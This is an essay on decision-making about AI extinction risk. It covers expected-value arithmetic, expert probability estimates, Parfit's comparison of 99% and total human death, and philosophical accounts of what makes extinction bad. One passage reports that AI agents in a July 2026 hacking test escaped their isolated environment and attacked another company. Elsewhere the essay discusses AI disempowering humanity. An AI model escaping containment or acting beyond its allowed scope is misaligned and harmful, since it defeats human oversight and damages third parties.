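# Extinction, Partial Survival and Present Welfare in Decisions about AI Risk

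## What outcomes are being compared?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Leading AI companies are trying to build it, and the people who study it disagree about whether it would enrich humanity or cause its extinction. Whether to build it, how soon and at what risk is both a technical and an ethical question. The ethical debate draws on older work about human extinction, the value of future generations and how people trade money or comfort against the risk of death.

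For anyone deciding whether to launch such a system, four broad outcomes matter:

- Life continues much as now. People go on dying of cancer, accidents and old age at roughly today's rates, which is a cost of waiting.
- Superintelligence arrives and everyone gains, through cures, longer lives and greater wealth.
- Many people die and some survive.
- Everyone dies.

A decision to launch superintelligence changes the odds of all four outcomes. The catastrophe probability is the chance that launching it kills everyone. People in the field call this P(doom), though many use that label for something broader.

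### Extinction, near-extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being, with no descendants. Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if people remain alive.

A plague that killed 99% of the 8 billion people now living would be a near-extinction, leaving 80 million survivors. It would also be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never got past subsistence farming, but not if, after a few thousand years, their descendants had cities, science and prospects as good as ours. The recovery probability is the chance that survivors of a near-extinction rebuild a civilisation with a future as good as the one at risk.

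An existential catastrophe could also happen without any deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and they allow that disempowered people could survive and prosper materially. For example, 8 billion people could be healthy and rich but have no realistic way to take back control from the AI systems that run their affairs. Judged by present welfare, this outcome belongs with the one in which everyone gains, but it is an existential catastrophe by the definition above.

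Humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed. If everyone became sterile tomorrow and no technology could overcome this, humanity would end when the last person died of old age.

### One gamble, two views

Take 8 billion people and a catastrophe probability of 10%. The figures in this example are there for easy arithmetic and forecast nothing.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Launching has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills no one, so its expected death toll is 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million. If another choice would certainly kill 800 million people and leave the other 7.2 billion alive, the two choices are equal by this measure, even though only launching could kill everyone.

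A 10% chance of extinction and a certain loss of 0.8 billion lives can be equally bad or very different, depending on whether future people count. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here the 8 billion already alive. Both options lose 0.8 billion of those lives in expectation, so they tie. On the impersonal view, the existence of future good lives also counts, whoever lives them. Suppose that 100 billion more people will be born if humanity survives. The gamble then loses 0.1 × 108 billion = 10.8 billion lives in expectation, which is 13.5 times as large as the certain loss. That loss remains 0.8 billion provided that the survivors carry on and the later 100 billion people are still born.

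Once the benefits of superintelligence are counted, the two views can support opposite decisions. Suppose each living person has 40 years left as things stand and would have 80 if superintelligence went well, while each later person lives 80 years either way.

- For people alive now, launching offers 0.9 × 80 = 72 expected years each, against 40 without it. Over 8 billion people that is a gain of 256 billion life-years, so the person-affecting view favours launching.
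- Later people have 100 billion × 80 = 8,000 billion life-years at stake, and a 10% risk to those costs 800 billion. On the impersonal view launching loses 544 billion life-years on balance.

The odds and the method of calculation are identical in both cases. Only the list of people who count has changed.

The comparison also depends on how the risk is spread over time. A hazard rate is the chance per year of dying, or of humanity ending, given survival so far. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over a decade, the yearly hazard *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05%, or 84 million expected deaths in the first year. Unlike a single gamble, a hazard can persist. If it stays at 1.05% a year for fifty years, humanity's chance of surviving the whole period is 59%.

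### Why the question is live at the end of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. An outside investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act on human intentions, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal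 view and that he rated the risk from today's models as low. He worried that researchers had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

The dispute was still unresolved in November. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher warned that building superintelligence with present methods would go "catastrophically wrong". He is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against doing so. The report contrasted his view with that of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the takeover risk is overblown and fears centralised control of AI more. President Trump has stressed winning the race with China and has preferred voluntary checks on new models to mandatory ones.

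### What the experts estimate

The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents were included in the analysis. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything.

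Respondents gave a single probability covering both extinction and disempowerment, so the typical respondent's figure for extinction alone could be a good deal lower than 10%. People tend to drop this qualification when they repeat the figure. Scher, for example, told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The sample also probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, and the answers date from before 2025.

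Other recent exercises estimated the chance of partial losses. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Sudden extinction would also meet the 10% threshold, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than they give this catastrophe.

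*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a million deaths (one person in 8,000) or 100 billion dollars in losses as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than extinction. It drew on three rounds of questions to 272 experts in late 2025, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

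Individual estimates range much more widely. The table below collects statements from interviews, posts and lists, which were not gathered as a sample. Business Insider put the question to six safety specialists, and Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) relayed their answers in November 2026. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed current and former laboratory staff whom it found through its own contacts, and it admits that safety teams are over-represented. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records the conditions people attached to their numbers. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported the estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gave in September. LeCun's estimate comes from the older list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

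| Who | Estimate | Event, period and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% | Extinction within a century, unless development changes course radically | Ημέρα |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reportedly) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
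| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% | Extinction, possibly within five years | Ημέρα |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no period given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% | Catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades | Ημέρα |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | SMARTmania |
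| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction within a decade | International Business Times |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", which people on the list define differently | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate this. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that some of the 50 Nordic researchers and experts polled by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet declined to try for the same reason. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a close variant of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The high numbers from laboratory staff may reflect what they have seen at work or which of them agree to be filmed,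 and present evidence is not enough to tell which. For extinction alone, an estimate of a few per cent this century fits the tournament and the expert panel, though well-informed people hold figures ten times higher and a hundred times lower.

### What the developers promise

The benefits that developers claim would come largely from research. Altman expects AI to accelerate science and help build better AI systems, which would speed up progress further. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts as a sign of its systems' progress. Extending everyone's life would take several further steps. There is less survey evidence on gains of that size than on the risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute left its questions about AI's benefits to the survey wave after the one on risks. A poll of 103 AI researchers in early October gives a rough idea of the general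 mood. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected good long-term effects for humanity and 9.7% expected extremely bad ones.

A reader commenting under Hanania's article pointed out that when the probability of catastrophe is put at 10%, much of the other 90% belongs to worlds in which AI never becomes superhuman and little changes. The chance of the good outcome is therefore less than 90%. The same reader noted that a system able to cure all disease would also be more capable of killing everyone. If that is right, the chance of disaster given a real superintelligence is higher than the headline figures, and so is the chance of a large gain.

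The researchers behind the 10% median disagree about what to do about it. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Some of that split comes from different forecasts, but people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about ethics. They may disagree about how partial and total loss compare, a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit posed by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. They may also disagree about what is bad about extinction beyond the deaths it involves, and about whether survival outranks present welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written on both sides of that last question. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, he examines how much risk longer lives for people now alive would justify. His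 older rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that impartial altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

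## Is losing everyone far worse than losing almost everyone?

Parfit's comparison takes up less than a page at the very end of a long book on rationality, personal identity and future generations. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war. He himself believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

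At today's population, killing 99% of people would mean 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million. If only deaths counted, the first loss would be 99 times as bad as the second, so Parfit's view that the second is worse has to rest on something else. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity lasts, many of them horribly and too young. The important difference seems to be that other people will outlive them.

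### Lost happiness and lost achievements

Parfit expected two very different groups to share his view, and both would appeal to the same fact. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to 0.43 seconds.)

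Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by the total happiness in them. In their view, losing the last survivors as well would destroy nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whom Parfit cites, thought the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime.

People in the other group see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. They think the highest achievements matter most, and those probably lie in future centuries. Parfit's favourite example was non-religious ethics. Few people had worked on it systematically before about 1960, so it had more room to progress than any other field.

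Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, finds this emphasis on ethics too narrow and extends the argument to all human achievement, including law, medicine and architecture. He grants that nobody may ever surpass Bach or Shakespeare, but extinction, he says, would still deprive the world of later artists of the same stature. He also argues that, progress aside, a world with people in it is richer because human beings can care for one another, and wrong one another, more deeply than other creatures can. This reason differs from Parfit's two because a few villages of survivors would preserve much of this value even if they never rebuilt a city.

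Future happiness and achievements on the scale Parfit had in mind both require the survivors to rebuild. Beckstead, Singer and Wage give the example of the Toba supervolcano, whose prehistoric eruption nearly wiped out early humans, according to one theory. If it had killed all of them, they argue, the death and suffering at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of the 100 billion lives since then and everything those people achieved. The example is persuasive partly because we know that the survivors' descendants went on to populate the planet. Nobody can know in advance whether the survivors of a future catastrophe would do the same.

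### When Parfit's claim holds

Parfit more or less assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would go on to have the long history he describes. Simple algebra shows how much his conclusion depends on this assumption.

Let *P* be the number of people alive, *N* the number of future lives at stake and *r* the recovery probability. Suppose that a present life and a future life count equally, and that survivors who fail to recover have no future worth counting. In expectation, the losses are then:

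- First step: 0.99*P* deaths, plus (1 − *r*)*N* future lives, because the survivors may never recover.
- Final step: 0.01*P* deaths, plus *rN* future lives, because extinction removes whatever chance of recovery the survivors had.

The final step is greater if 0.01*P* + *rN* > 0.99*P* + (1 − *r*)*N*, which simplifies to

*r* > 1/2 + 0.49 *P*/*N*.

If the future holds a hundred times as many people as are now alive, the recovery probability has to exceed about 50.5%. An even longer future barely lowers this threshold, which never drops below one half. If survivors are more likely to fail than to recover, most of the expected loss of the future has already happened by the time 99% are dead.

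The argument so far concerns only which step is greater. Parfit claimed that the final step is "very much greater", which takes much more to establish. The table gives the size of the final step as a multiple of the first for several illustrative values of *N* and *r*.

| Future lives at stake | Recovery probability at which the steps are equal | Multiple if *r* = 90% | Multiple if *r* = 99% | Multiple if *r* = 100% |
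|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No such value | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *N* = *P* | 99% | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| *N* = 7.5*P* | 56.5% | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| *N* = 100*P* | 50.5% | 8.2 | 50 | 101 |
| *N* = 1,000,000*P* | Just over 50% | 9.0 | 99 | About 1 million |

For a very large future, the final step is about *r*/(1 − *r*) times as great as the first, whatever the exact size of *N*. It is ten times as great if the probability of recovery is about 91%, and a hundred times as great if that probability is about 99%. Parfit's claim in its full strength therefore depends partly on a prediction that survivors would recover, and someone could accept everything he says about value and still doubt that prediction.

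Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, quantifies Parfit's comparison in life-years. He supposes a stable population of 10 billion for the next billion years, and assumes that survivors of the 99% war would return to that level within a thousand years. The 99% war would then lose a little under 8,000 billion life-years compared with peace, and extinction would lose more than 9 billion billion on top of that, over a million times as many. This ratio depends heavily on the assumption that recovery is certain. If there is a 1% chance that the survivors never recover, the first loss grows by 100 million billion life-years in expectation, and the ratio drops to 99.

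*N* could also be much smaller than Parfit supposed. A review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books discusses his estimate that humanity faces a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century. If the same risk recurred every century, the reviewer calculates, humanity could expect to last only another six centuries. A steady population of 8 billion, living 80 years each, would then mean 60 billion future lives, or 7.5 for each person now alive. The final step would be at most 7.6 times as great as the first, even if recovery were certain. Constant risk is the reviewer's simplification, and a civilisation that learned to manage its dangers would have a far larger *N*. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this dependence on later risk to argue against giving survival priority.

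The top row of the table, where *N* is zero, represents the person-affecting view. On that view the ordinary intuition is right, because the first step is 99 times as great as the final one. The intuition also holds if *N* is positive but below 0.98*P*, because no recovery probability is then high enough to make the final step the greater one. Someone who gives each future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one should use the row for *N* = *P* when *N* is 100*P*. In that row, the two steps are equal only if survivors have a 99% chance of recovery. All of this assumes that future lives would be good. Pettigrew takes seriously the possibility of a long future in which most people suffer, and if that were the likely future, *N* would count against survival.

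With the same figures (*N* = 100*P* and a 90% recovery probability), extinction is about nine times as bad as near-extinction, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the chance of near-extinction by about nine points. If recovery is certain, one point of extinction risk outweighs a hundred points of near-extinction risk, so even a small risk of extinction would take precedence over a near-certain loss of 99% of people.

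In an AI catastrophe, the recovery probability may depend on what the system does afterwards. Survivors of a nuclear war can begin to rebuild once it ends, but a superintelligence that had killed 99% of humanity might still be running, and it might prevent the rest from ever regaining control. In that case *r* is close to zero and near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction, since nearly the whole future is lost with the first 99%. Under Parfit's own values, the ranking of the two steps would then reverse.

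### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert (2018) pointed out in a conference talk, *Psychology of existential risk*, that Parfit's passage contains both an ethical claim and a guess about what most people think. Experiments can test only the guess. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students.

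They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst, as most did, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying.

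Participants were split at random between a control group, which read only the three outcomes, and groups that read altered versions:

- In the animals version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilisation version, 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children, and nobody died.
- The salience version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% but would have no future after losing everyone.
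- In the utopia version, humanity went on to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", after a recovery period if 80% had died.

The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking judged the final step greater. The students read only the control and utopia versions.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 36.9% (24 of 65) |
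| Animals | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) | – |
| Sterilisation | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) | – |
| Salience | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) | – |
| Utopia | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 76.8% (63 of 82) |

Parfit correctly guessed that most people would disagree with him. Fewer than a quarter of the British control group shared his view, even though the 80% version made it easier to accept than his own 99% version would have. Going from peace to an 80% loss kills four times as many people as going from there to extinction, compared with 99 times as many in Parfit's version. An 80% loss also leaves 1.6 billion people to rebuild.

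The ranking question excluded a fair number of people, including a third of the students in the control group. If everyone who read each version is counted, the British shares are about 19% for control, 38% to 40% for the next three versions and 67% for utopia, so the pattern is still there. Some of the test statistics printed for the British study do not match the counts, but recalculating them from the counts shows differences from the control group at least as strong as those reported.

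Schubert and colleagues offer two explanations for the control result: people feel for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, and they neglect the long term. The sterilisation version, in which nobody dies, suggests that the first explanation is incomplete. If sympathy for the dead were the main reason for the control result, most participants given this version should have judged losing everyone far worse than losing almost everyone. Fewer than half did in Britain, and in the United States the increase over the control group was small enough to be chance. Mass childlessness also harms living people, which may account for some of this. But many participants probably didn't think about the lost future until somebody mentioned it.

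Another possible reason is that participants doubted the survivors would recover. The control version cannot rule this out because it doesn't mention recovery. When 80% die, the algebra above makes the second step the greater loss only if the chance of recovery exceeds 1/2 + 0.3 *P*/*N*. A participant who thought recovery less likely than not could therefore agree with Parfit about the value of the future and still choose the first step. The reminder in the salience version mentions both the long future and the possibility of recovery, so it may have changed people's forecasts as well as their attention.

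The utopia version removes the doubt about recovery by making it part of the story. Still, 50 of the 215 British participants and 52 of the 157 Americans judged the first step greater. That answer is inconsistent with giving future lives equal weight when recovery is certain and the future is very long and very good. These participants presumably give future lives little or no weight, or did not think the comparison through.

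The researchers also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, mostly through effective altruism channels. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 chose the final step in the control version and 35 of 37 in the utopia version. The sample is tiny and heavily selected, but the results suggest that people's answers to the question are related to how they act.

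### How much should these answers count?

Moral philosophers often treat intuitions as evidence, but an intuition that many people drop after one short reminder is weak evidence. Schubert (2019) suggested in a blog post that answers about extinction may be especially easy to shift because most people have hardly thought about the subject. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. This is at most weak evidence that he is right, since people who do well on such tests can share a mistake about ethics.

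The altered versions are also somewhat suspect, because the prompts about the future all pushed answers in the same direction. No group read a description of what 6.4 billion deaths would mean, which might have pushed answers back towards the first step. The question also offered only two options, so it could not separate people who found the final step slightly greater from those who, like Parfit, found it very much greater.

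Part of the disagreement may be about facts. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be roughly as good as the present. The better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. When they were asked whether an extra happy person makes the world better, their average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale. The public therefore had no settled view on whether *N* should count, and a survey can't answer that question.

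### Bad, but not the top priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024, but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. The researchers supplied the list of reasons, so participants might not have thought of these unprompted.

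When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% to deserve top priority. For Chinese respondents, the medians were 15% and 40%.

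Two experiments tried to change those priorities:

- Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a threat to a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This cut their median threshold for human extinction to 9.5%, against 20% in the control group. Their willingness to put resources into preventing extinction did not change.
- In a study of 568 Americans, some took a 10 to 15 minute lesson in expected value. It changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, against 12% for people who had no lesson.

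A short reminder changed many people's verdict on Parfit's comparison, but a longer lesson did not change their spending priorities. Perhaps people who accept that extinction would be uniquely bad still feel they owe more to those who are ill or poor now. Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine that possibility rigorously.

Surveys about AI have mostly measured perceived likelihood or worry. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants in a 2023 American survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but this doesn't measure how much worse they would find extinction than losing 80% or 99% of people. A University of Zurich study reported by Neuroscience News found that people worried much more about present harms from AI, such as bias and job losses, than about future catastrophes. An AI version of Parfit's question would have to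 separate extinction from permanent disempowerment, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* combined in a single question. It would also have to specify whether the system is still in control after most people are dead, because the survivors' chance of recovery depends on it.

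## What kind of harm is extinction?

Parfit's claim that the final step is far greater than the first depends on counting future lives. But extinction might also be worse than the sum of its deaths for reasons that have little to do with how many people would have lived later. Mogensen remarks that many people think human extinction would be a tragedy but agree less on why. The reason affects how much worse it is to lose everyone than almost everyone, and whether AI systems that outlived us would make up for any of the loss.

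### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Torres (2023) counts at least six types of extinction that matter for ethics, and separates going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct is the process that ends humanity, which might be a week of mass killing or a century without births. Being extinct is the state that follows, in which no people exist. People make a similar distinction about their own deaths. Some dread the pain of dying but not the thought of no longer existing, and others dread both.

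Most extinction catastrophes combine the harm of going extinct with any harm in being extinct. To separate them, suppose that everyone alive decides, without being deceived or pressured, not to have children. Nobody dies early, and machines care for the last generation in old age. After about 120 years the last person dies peacefully. Going extinct in this way seems to harm nobody, so anyone who still thinks the outcome is bad must think there is something bad about being extinct.

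Humanity will eventually end, because the universe will run short of the energy that living things need. Any harm in being extinct therefore comes from ending soon instead of much later.

### Future lives that never begin

Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's wellbeing, count a happy life that never begins as a loss, and extinction prevents all such lives. Sidgwick therefore called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime, so for him even the peaceful ending above would be a disaster.

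Bostrom and Ord both argue that extinction would be bad because of the welfare it would prevent, though each also has other reasons for wanting humanity to survive. Bostrom stresses the possible number of future lives, which he calculates could reach 10⁵⁸ if our descendants settled space and ran digital minds on enormous computers. Ord also stresses how good future lives could be. In a passage quoted in Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023), he imagines descendants with greater empathy, better memories and new forms of art. He doubts that humans, a single species of ape with a few thousand years of civilisation, have come anywhere near the best possible life.

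Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* gives a more modest estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity survives another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion years. That gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. A steady population of 8 billion people living 80 years each would have 100 million births a year, which makes a billion billion expected future lives. Nearly all of them come from a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the total depends heavily on a guess about a very unlikely future.

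Many philosophers reject the starting point. They think we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to create additional people who would be happy. The underlying thought, which John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Couples who decide not to have a child, for example, rarely think they have made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy.

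Neutrality has its own problems, though. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses Broome's complaint that it is "greedy", meaning that it swallows up real harms. Three small worlds show how this happens:

- World A contains only Ann, whose life is worth 5.
- World B contains Ann at 5 and Bob at 1.
- World C contains Ann at 4 and Bob at 4.

If adding Bob is neutral, B is neither better nor worse than A. C is better than B, because it has more wellbeing and shares it more equally. So C can't be worse than A, since B would then be worse than A too. Yet Ann has a fifth less wellbeing in C than in A, and the only other difference is that Bob exists, which is supposed to be neutral.

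Another objection is that future happiness counts, but the total is not the right measure of the loss. Owen Clifton, in a paper summarised by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. For example, 10 billion people with 100 units of happiness each have 1 trillion units in total. A tyranny over 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, has twice as much. If the total were the right measure, losing the tyranny to extinction would be twice as bad as losing the utopia, which seems backwards.

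Judging by average happiness avoids that result, but Hear This Idea shows that it has a worse one. If a world contains one person in unbearable agony, adding a billion people in slightly milder agony raises the average and so counts as an improvement. Beard warns that every known way of comparing populations of different sizes has some implication this bad.

These problems weaken confidence in the total view but don't show that future lives count for nothing. Knutzen, whose own account of extinction does not depend on the value of future lives, finds it plausible that coming into existence can benefit a person, even though that person would not otherwise have existed to miss out. He thinks this is at least a weak reason to create happy people. If such reasons add up, a weak reason for each of a billion billion future people could amount to a great deal.

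### Harm to people already alive

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for the people it kills, hurts or bereaves. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Roughly, an act is wrong on this theory if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People reject principles because of what those principles would do to them personally.

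She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would destroy rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

Extinction wrongs people only by causing them pain, early death or despair, which give them grounds to object. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and civilisation is not a person who could. Human extinction would therefore wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

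This claim is about wrongness, whereas the utilitarian claim was about how good or bad an outcome is. An outcome can be terrible without anybody having acted wrongly, as it would be if an asteroid killed everyone. Similarly, someone could hold that voluntary childlessness wrongs nobody but is still a great pity.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute an assumption they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that never coming into existence cannot harm a merely possible person. That assumption seems hard to give up, because if it is false, every decision not to have a child might harm the child who would have existed. A defender of future people may do better to say that existence can be a benefit without claiming that non-existence is a harm, which is roughly Knutzen's position.

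An imaginary bargain is a harder case for the person-affecting view. Suppose a superintelligence offered everyone ten years so good that each was worth nine ordinary ones, followed by a sudden and painless death. Those ten years would be worth 90 ordinary years, more than most newborns can expect, and anyone who would still lose out would get enough extra to benefit too. If only the lives of people already alive matter, accepting would be an improvement because everyone would be better off. A contractualist would object only if someone had refused. Many people would still think that something had gone badly wrong, but if the person-affecting view is right, that reaction is a mistake.

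### Is humanity worth keeping for its own sake?

Frick offers a way to care about humanity's survival without wanting as many happy people as possible. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as wonders of nature and great works of art may be, and that the right response to such a thing is to sustain it. Somebody who values blue whales wants the species to last but needn't want as many whales as the sea can hold. Similarly, humanity's value could give us reason to ensure that there are future generations, even if no individual happy life adds value by existing.

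It is less clear what the valuable thing is. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways and don't agree on what it means. If it means the biological species, a few thousand people in permanent misery would be enough to preserve it. If it means civilisation, a war whose survivors never rebuilt would destroy it, even if many people were still alive. Frick's account also needs to cover cases where people don't want children. Perhaps humanity's value gives them a reason to reconsider, but few would accept that it gives anyone a right to force them.

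Samuel Scheffler starts instead from the things people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. Somebody working on a cancer treatment that is decades away would have little reason to go on. Scheffler thinks people would also see less reason to pursue scholarship, art and much else that they do without a distant goal. In a second version, humanity becomes infertile and gradually dies out, without anyone dying early. He expects apathy and despair in this case too. People's confidence in their own pursuits seems to depend on others living after them.

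Scheffler's account also appeals to attachment. On Knutzen's reading, people are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history, and valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Knutzen objects that this favours preservation over progress, since a future in which culture never changed again would satisfy it. A more basic difficulty is that if extinction is bad because of what people care about, it becomes less bad when they stop caring. The contented last generation in the childlessness case may have good lives and may not feel that anything has lost its point. Scheffler could reply that they are wrong about the value of what is ending, but his argument would then rest on humanity's value, as Frick's does, rather than on people's attitudes.

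### Debts and unfinished work

Other philosophers argue from what we owe past generations. Those generations built the institutions, medicines and knowledge we now enjoy, often trusting that people after them would benefit. On this view, we would betray that trust if we let humanity end. Hear This Idea connects this thought with Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Patrick Kaczmarek and Beard developed an argument of this kind in a 2020 paper. Knutzen describes two forms of the argument, one based on gratitude for what past people gave up and the other on a duty to make their sacrifices worthwhile.

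Neither form easily explains why the debt requires *more people*. The dead will not know whether we honor it. Their sacrifices also can't make a pointless project worth continuing, just as having paid for a ticket is no reason to sit through a bad film. Many of them, such as slaves and conscripts, were forced to work and never offered us anything, and it is hard to say what they would have wanted from us. The argument is more convincing when the project is worthwhile on other grounds, but then those grounds provide much of the reason to continue it.

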